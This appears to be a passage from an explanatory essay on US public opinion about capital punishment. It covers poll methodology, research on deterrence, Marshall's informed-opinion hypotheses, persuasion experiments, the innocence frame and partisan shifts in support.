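Much of the gap between the two pollsters probably comes from how they ask. Pew's respondents answer online, while Gallup was still using telephone interviews in 2025. *Death penalty draws more Americans' support online than in telephone surveys* (Daniller and Kiley, 2021) compares online and telephone polls that Pew ran at nearly the same time between 2019 and 2020. Support was 9 to 13 points higher online. The difference was largest among Democrats, with 49% in favor online and 32% by telephone in August 2020. Some people may not want to tell an interviewer that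 they favor executions, in which case the online figure is likely to be closer to what people think.

Only telephone polls go back far enough to show the long decline in support for capital punishment. In Pew's telephone polls, support fell from 78% in 1996 to 52% in 2020. If people became more embarrassed over those years to admit favoring executions, telephone polls have exaggerated the fall. Pew didn't ask the question online until 2019, so its own polls can't show whether this happened.

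Poll results also depend on the wording of the question. In Pew's survey, 68% said the death penalty is morally justified when someone commits a crime like murder. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) reports that only 52% told Gallup in June 2026 that it is morally acceptable, down from 71% in 2006. Support also drops when pollsters offer an alternative. NPR's *Amid talk of public execution, public opinion on death penalty is split* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 60% preferred life without parole. The historian Daniel LaChance told NPR that support is widespread but shallow.

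### What researchers know about deterrence

In Pew's survey, 59% of Americans said the death penalty doesn't deter serious crimes and 39% said it does, but researchers can't determine which view is correct.

The most authoritative review of research on deterrence is the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). Some of the studies it covers suggest that executions save many lives, others that they increase murder, and others that they make no difference. The committee concluded that this research "is not informative" about which is true and recommended against using it to decide policy. An earlier committee reached much the same conclusion in 1978.

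The committee objected to how researchers had framed the problem as well as to their data. A murderer in a state with the death penalty usually goes to prison, often for life, so the useful question is how much executions add to the deterrent effect of a long sentence. None of the studies accounted for how severe those sentences were. States that execute people may also give longer prison sentences, and those could explain a low murder rate.

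The studies also depended on guesses about what potential murderers know. Many assumed that people respond to the actual risk of execution, but even experts can't agree on how to calculate that risk. Only 15% of those sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed by the time of the review, and courts had reversed many of the other sentences. No study had measured what risk potential murderers think they face.

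These criticisms don't show that executions fail to deter. A study that finds no significant effect may have been unable to detect one, and the committee said its conclusion favored neither side. Under Bayes' rule, such a study has a likelihood ratio of about one, so a reader who is 80% sure that executions deter should still be 80% sure after reading it.

The invented studies in the 1979 experiment compared murder rates between states and over time. The committee later criticized these kinds of comparison, so a student who found neither study convincing judged them much as the committee would have.

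Stephen Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, used a newer method to study four states that had suspended executions (Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania). He combined data from other states to estimate what each state's homicide rate would have been without the suspension. Actual rates were lower than these estimates in all four states, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. He found no sign that suspending executions led to more homicides. But none of the four had carried out many executions beforehand, so there was little deterrent to remove, and the result is weaker evidence about states that execute more people, such as Texas.

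### Would informed people oppose the death penalty?

In 1972, the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then practiced it. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result, and in his opinion (Marshall (1972), in *Furman v. Georgia*) he made claims about public opinion that researchers have been testing ever since. They usually state them as three hypotheses:

1. Most people know very little about the death penalty.
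2. If they knew more, most of them would oppose it.
3. Information will have little effect on people who support it as retribution.

Marshall needed these claims for a legal argument. He thought a punishment could be unconstitutional if the public found it morally unacceptable, but polls showed that the public supported the death penalty. He answered that the opinion of informed citizens is what counts, and that they would find the death penalty "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". The phrase is from his later dissent (Marshall, in *Gregg v. Georgia*), written in 1976 after many states had passed new death penalty laws. He conceded there that the new laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found acceptable, but didn't think they were conclusive.

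Campaigners still make the same prediction. Abraham Bonowitz of Death Penalty Action said after the latest Gallup poll that "the more you know about capital punishment, the less you like it".

Education is a poor proxy for knowledge of the death penalty, but it offers a quick check on whether learning more turns people against it. Among Democrats in Pew's survey, support falls from 60% of those who didn't go to college to 36% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, it falls only from 87% to 81%. If learning more had this effect regardless of people's politics, we might expect a larger drop among Republicans. Educated Democrats may instead be better at picking up what other Democrats think.

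### Do people's reasons drive their support?

Marshall's second hypothesis assumes that people support the death penalty because of what they believe about it. Ellsworth and Ross questioned this in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), after surveying 500 people in Northern California. About 59% favored the death penalty and 31% opposed it. Most knew little about the facts and said their position wouldn't change if their belief about deterrence turned out to be wrong.

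When Ellsworth and Ross asked for reasons, people tended to agree with every reason on their own side. Supporters said that executions deter murder and save money, and that murderers deserve to die. These claims are largely unrelated, so someone who judged each separately would probably accept some and reject others. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people take a position first, as part of how they see themselves, and find reasons afterwards. But people are poor at predicting what would change their minds, so their answers about deterrence are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

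Pew Research Center's 2026 survey shows a similar link between positions and beliefs. The table, from Pew's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified*, gives the share of people who said the death penalty deters serious crime.

| | Favor the death penalty | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 17% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 59% | 33% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 38% | 12% |

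Only half of Americans who favor the death penalty say it deters crime. Further evidence against deterrence gives the rest, about a third of all American adults, no new reason to change their position.

The other half may be harder to persuade than they seem. Liu and Ditto's experiment on moral essays suggests that some of them probably believe in deterrence because they approve of executions. Party also affects belief in deterrence, separately from support for the death penalty. Republicans who oppose the death penalty are almost as likely to believe in deterrence as Democrats who favor it.

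Many supporters also accept the unwelcome fact that an innocent person might be put to death. In the same survey, 73% of adults said there is some risk of this, and 66% favored the death penalty. At least 39% of adults (66 + 73 − 100), or about six in ten supporters, must therefore both favor it and accept that risk.

### What happens after a whole course?

The criminologist Robert Bohm tested Marshall's hypotheses by teaching college courses on the death penalty. Students spent far longer on the subject than participants in a survey experiment do, and by the end they knew more and were generally less supportive of the death penalty. But Bohm and Vogel reported in *More than ten years after* (2004) that former students' opinions had moved back close to where they started.

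This rebound could have several causes. The students may have forgotten the evidence, as people forgot statistics about restaurants within a day in Graeber and colleagues' experiments. They may have heard opposing arguments after they left. Or their views may never have changed as much as they told the professor who was about to grade them. Only this last explanation would mean that the course had failed to persuade them in the first place.

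*Can information change public opinion?* (Cochran and Chamlin, 2005) compared students who took a class on the death penalty with students who didn't. The results also suggested that information lowers support for the death penalty. But the students weren't randomly assigned, and people who choose such a class may already be more open to changing their minds.

### Statistics or arguments about consistency?

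The courses mixed many kinds of information. In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) separated two of them. They recruited 504 people online and analyzed the answers of the 405 who passed attention checks. Everyone read three arguments against the death penalty, one each on retribution, deterrence and cost.

Half of the participants read statistical arguments based on material from the Death Penalty Information Center. For example, they read that 88% of experts rejected the idea that the death penalty deters murder. The others read arguments that a reason for supporting the death penalty conflicts with another belief they probably hold. The argument about cost was that we don't normally let money decide whether a person lives or dies, so we shouldn't here either.

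Participants rated their agreement with three reasons for the death penalty on a seven-point scale before and after reading. Average agreement fell by 0.68 points among people who read statistics (95% interval 0.57 to 0.78) and by 0.25 points among those who read the arguments about consistency (0.16 to 0.35).

The researchers also compared the two groups on 13 statements that everyone rated afterward. The next table shows the differences in the units of the statistical model, not points on the seven-point scale. A negative number means that people who read statistics were less favorable to the death penalty.

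| Outcome | Statistics compared with consistency arguments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 statements | −0.58 | −0.80 to −0.35 |
| General support for the death penalty | −0.49 | −0.88 to −0.08 |

Statistics had a larger advantage on statements about deterrence, cost and general support than on statements about retribution, as Marshall's third hypothesis would predict. Statistics can correct people's underestimates of what executions cost, but they can't show that a murderer deserves to live.

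The comparison was uneven in one respect. The argument about cost contained nothing against the belief that executions are cheaper than life in prison, so its readers had no reason to change that belief. The comparison on general support is fairer, and statistics still did better there, though the interval runs from a trivial difference to a substantial one.

Nobody in the experiment read neutral material. People's answers before and after reading suggest that both kinds of argument changed opinions, but some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Miske and colleagues also kept recruiting until the evidence passed a threshold they had set in advance. They disclosed this rule, but stopping this way tends to make an effect look somewhat larger than it is. They measured opinions immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would have faded, as those of Bohm's students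 did.

In a further analysis, beliefs about cost predicted support for capital punishment more strongly than the desire for retribution or beliefs about deterrence did. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that policymakers hoping to change people's views focus on relevant statistics instead of moral appeals. The advice may be sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because favoring executions may lead people to assume they are cheap.

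The text also gave participants only half of the picture on deterrence. It described studies claiming a deterrent effect as "fundamentally flawed". The National Research Council would agree, but it thought the studies that found no effect were uninformative too. Participants who were persuaded that executions don't deter murder therefore went further than the research allows.

### Does evidence of racial bias backfire?

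One experiment seemed to show that an argument against the death penalty could increase support for it. In *Persuasion and Resistance* (2007), the political scientists Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz randomly varied a question in a national survey. They simply asked some people for their view. They first told others that some people think the death penalty is unfair, either because most of those executed are Black or because too many innocent people are executed.

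Black respondents became less supportive of capital punishment after hearing either the argument about innocence or the one about race. White respondents hardly reacted to the argument about innocence, but their support rose by about 12 percentage points after the one about race. Peffley and Hurwitz linked this to what people think causes crime. White respondents who blamed high crime rates among Black Americans on the offenders' character rather than on an unfair justice system were more likely to reject the argument about race.

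The finding became a standard reason to warn campaigners against talking about race. But Butler, Nyhan and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Revisiting white backlash* and didn't find the increase. The original result may have been due to chance, or white Americans may have begun to respond differently to the argument between the surveys. Either way, there is no longer good evidence for the warning.

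The failed replication doesn't mean that the argument persuades people. In Pew's survey, Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about racial bias than about any other aspect of the death penalty, with 77% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats saying that Black and white people are equally likely to be sentenced to death for similar crimes. The brief argument also gave listeners no evidence of bias. Even if sentencing were fair, most of those executed could be Black if most of those convicted of the worst murders were Black. A listener could reasonably want to know more before changing position.

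### The innocence frame

*The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, 2008) offers the best-known explanation of the long decline in support for capital punishment. It attributes the decline to a change in framing, meaning which part of the issue gets attention. For decades, Americans had mostly argued about whether it is right to kill murderers. In the 1990s, journalists began to write more about people sentenced to death for crimes they hadn't committed, and the argument turned to whether courts make too many mistakes. The researchers coded decades of *New York Times* coverage and found that its tone had become much less favorable to the death penalty. Public support and the number of death sentences fell over the same period.

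The risk of executing innocent people can be a more persuasive argument against the death penalty than evidence about deterrence. For someone who supports the death penalty because they think murderers deserve to die, a study of murder rates is beside the point. But executing an innocent person isn't retribution, so wrongful convictions give them a reason to oppose the death penalty without giving up their moral view.

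Exonerations provide both a statistic and individual stories. According to NPR, the Death Penalty Information Center has counted 203 people since 1972 who were exonerated after receiving a death sentence, and each of them can tell a reporter what happened. *Framing Innocence* (Norris and Mullinix, 2020), an experiment that used exoneration totals and an account of one wrongful conviction, found that such information can lower support for the death penalty.

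A single mention didn't have that effect on the white respondents in Peffley and Hurwitz's survey. Many people have also accepted the message without changing their position, since at least 39% of adults favor the death penalty while accepting that it may kill an innocent person. The frame may work mainly through years of repetition, which no experiment has reproduced.

One dramatic story may change few minds, as a recent case shows. On September 30, 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of a lethal drug. Gallup began its poll the next day. Campaigners told *Newsweek* that botched executions had horrified Americans, but support for the death penalty was only 3 points lower than a year before. Gallup called the two results statistically similar, according to Catholic Standard's *Poll* (2026). With about 1,000 people in the first poll and 1,200 in the second,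 the difference has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so Pike's case could have lowered support by several points or had no effect.

### Other explanations for the long decline

Support for the death penalty rose after 1976 and peaked in 1994, which Gallup called "a time of heightened public concern about crime" (reposted in AllSides' *U.S. Support for Death Penalty Holds Above Majority Level* (2020)). Crime then fell steeply and support fell with it, as we would expect if people want harsher punishment when they are afraid. If so, support should recover when people start to worry again. *Support for Death Penalty Still at Historic Lows Despite Surge in Crime*, from the conservative polling group America's New Majority Project, reports that it didn't during one later rise in concern. Fear of crime may therefore explain the peak better than it explains why support is still falling.

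Support for the death penalty falls as younger Americans, who favor it less, replace older ones. In Pew's survey, 59% of adults under 30 favored it, compared with 67% of those aged 65 and over. That gap is too small to account for most of a 31-point fall in support.

Many Americans seem to have changed their minds about the death penalty during their own lifetimes. People who were adults in 1994, when Gallup found 80% support, are now at least 50. In Pew's online survey, between 67% and 70% of Americans that age favored the death penalty. Support has run 9 to 13 points higher in online polls than in telephone polls, so the equivalent telephone figure would be 54% to 61%. This comparison is rough because it mixes two pollsters and ignores who has died or immigrated since 1994.

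Generational change and the innocence frame may also overlap as explanations. Gallup points out that younger people grew up while states were suspending or abolishing the death penalty, often because of innocent prisoners (NewsNation's *Support for death penalty falls to lowest level in decades*).

Most of the decline in support for the death penalty since 2000 has been among Democrats and independents. The Gallup figures below come from Anderson (2025), in *Facts About the Death Penalty*.

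| In favor | 2000 | 2025 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| Independents | 68% | 47% | −21 |
| Democrats | 56% | 32% | −24 |

If the three groups were equally large, overall support would have fallen from 68% to 53% without any change among Republicans. Republicans saw the same drop in crime as everyone else and could read about the same exonerations, so neither fully explains the decline. They may have read different news, or the death penalty may have become a sign of which political side a person is on. Republican support was down to 73% in October 2026, but one poll with a few hundred Republicans isn't enough to show that their views have begun to shift too.

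Party is a weaker explanation for the first years of the decline. On the same assumption of equal groups, support fell from 80% in 1994 to about 68% in 2000, when most Democrats were still in favor. Six years is also too short for a new generation to have made much difference. The timing fits both falling crime and the new attention to innocence, which came at about the same time.

### What polls can't show

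Declining belief in deterrence is unlikely to explain why support has fallen in Gallup's polls since 2015. The share of Americans who believe in deterrence was 35% that year and has stayed between 35% and 39% in every survey listed by Pew Research Center (2026). The share who find the death penalty morally acceptable has fallen by 19 points since 2006. Moral views may have changed first and lowered support, but it is equally possible that people who turned against the death penalty because of wrongful convictions now describe it as wrong.

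Gallup also interviews different people each time. A Democrat who favored executions in 2000 may have changed position or become a Republican, and either would lower support among Democrats in the next poll. To tell which happened, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record their party, what they believed about crime and innocence, and which of these changed first. Even then, something the researchers didn't ask about could have changed both party and beliefs.
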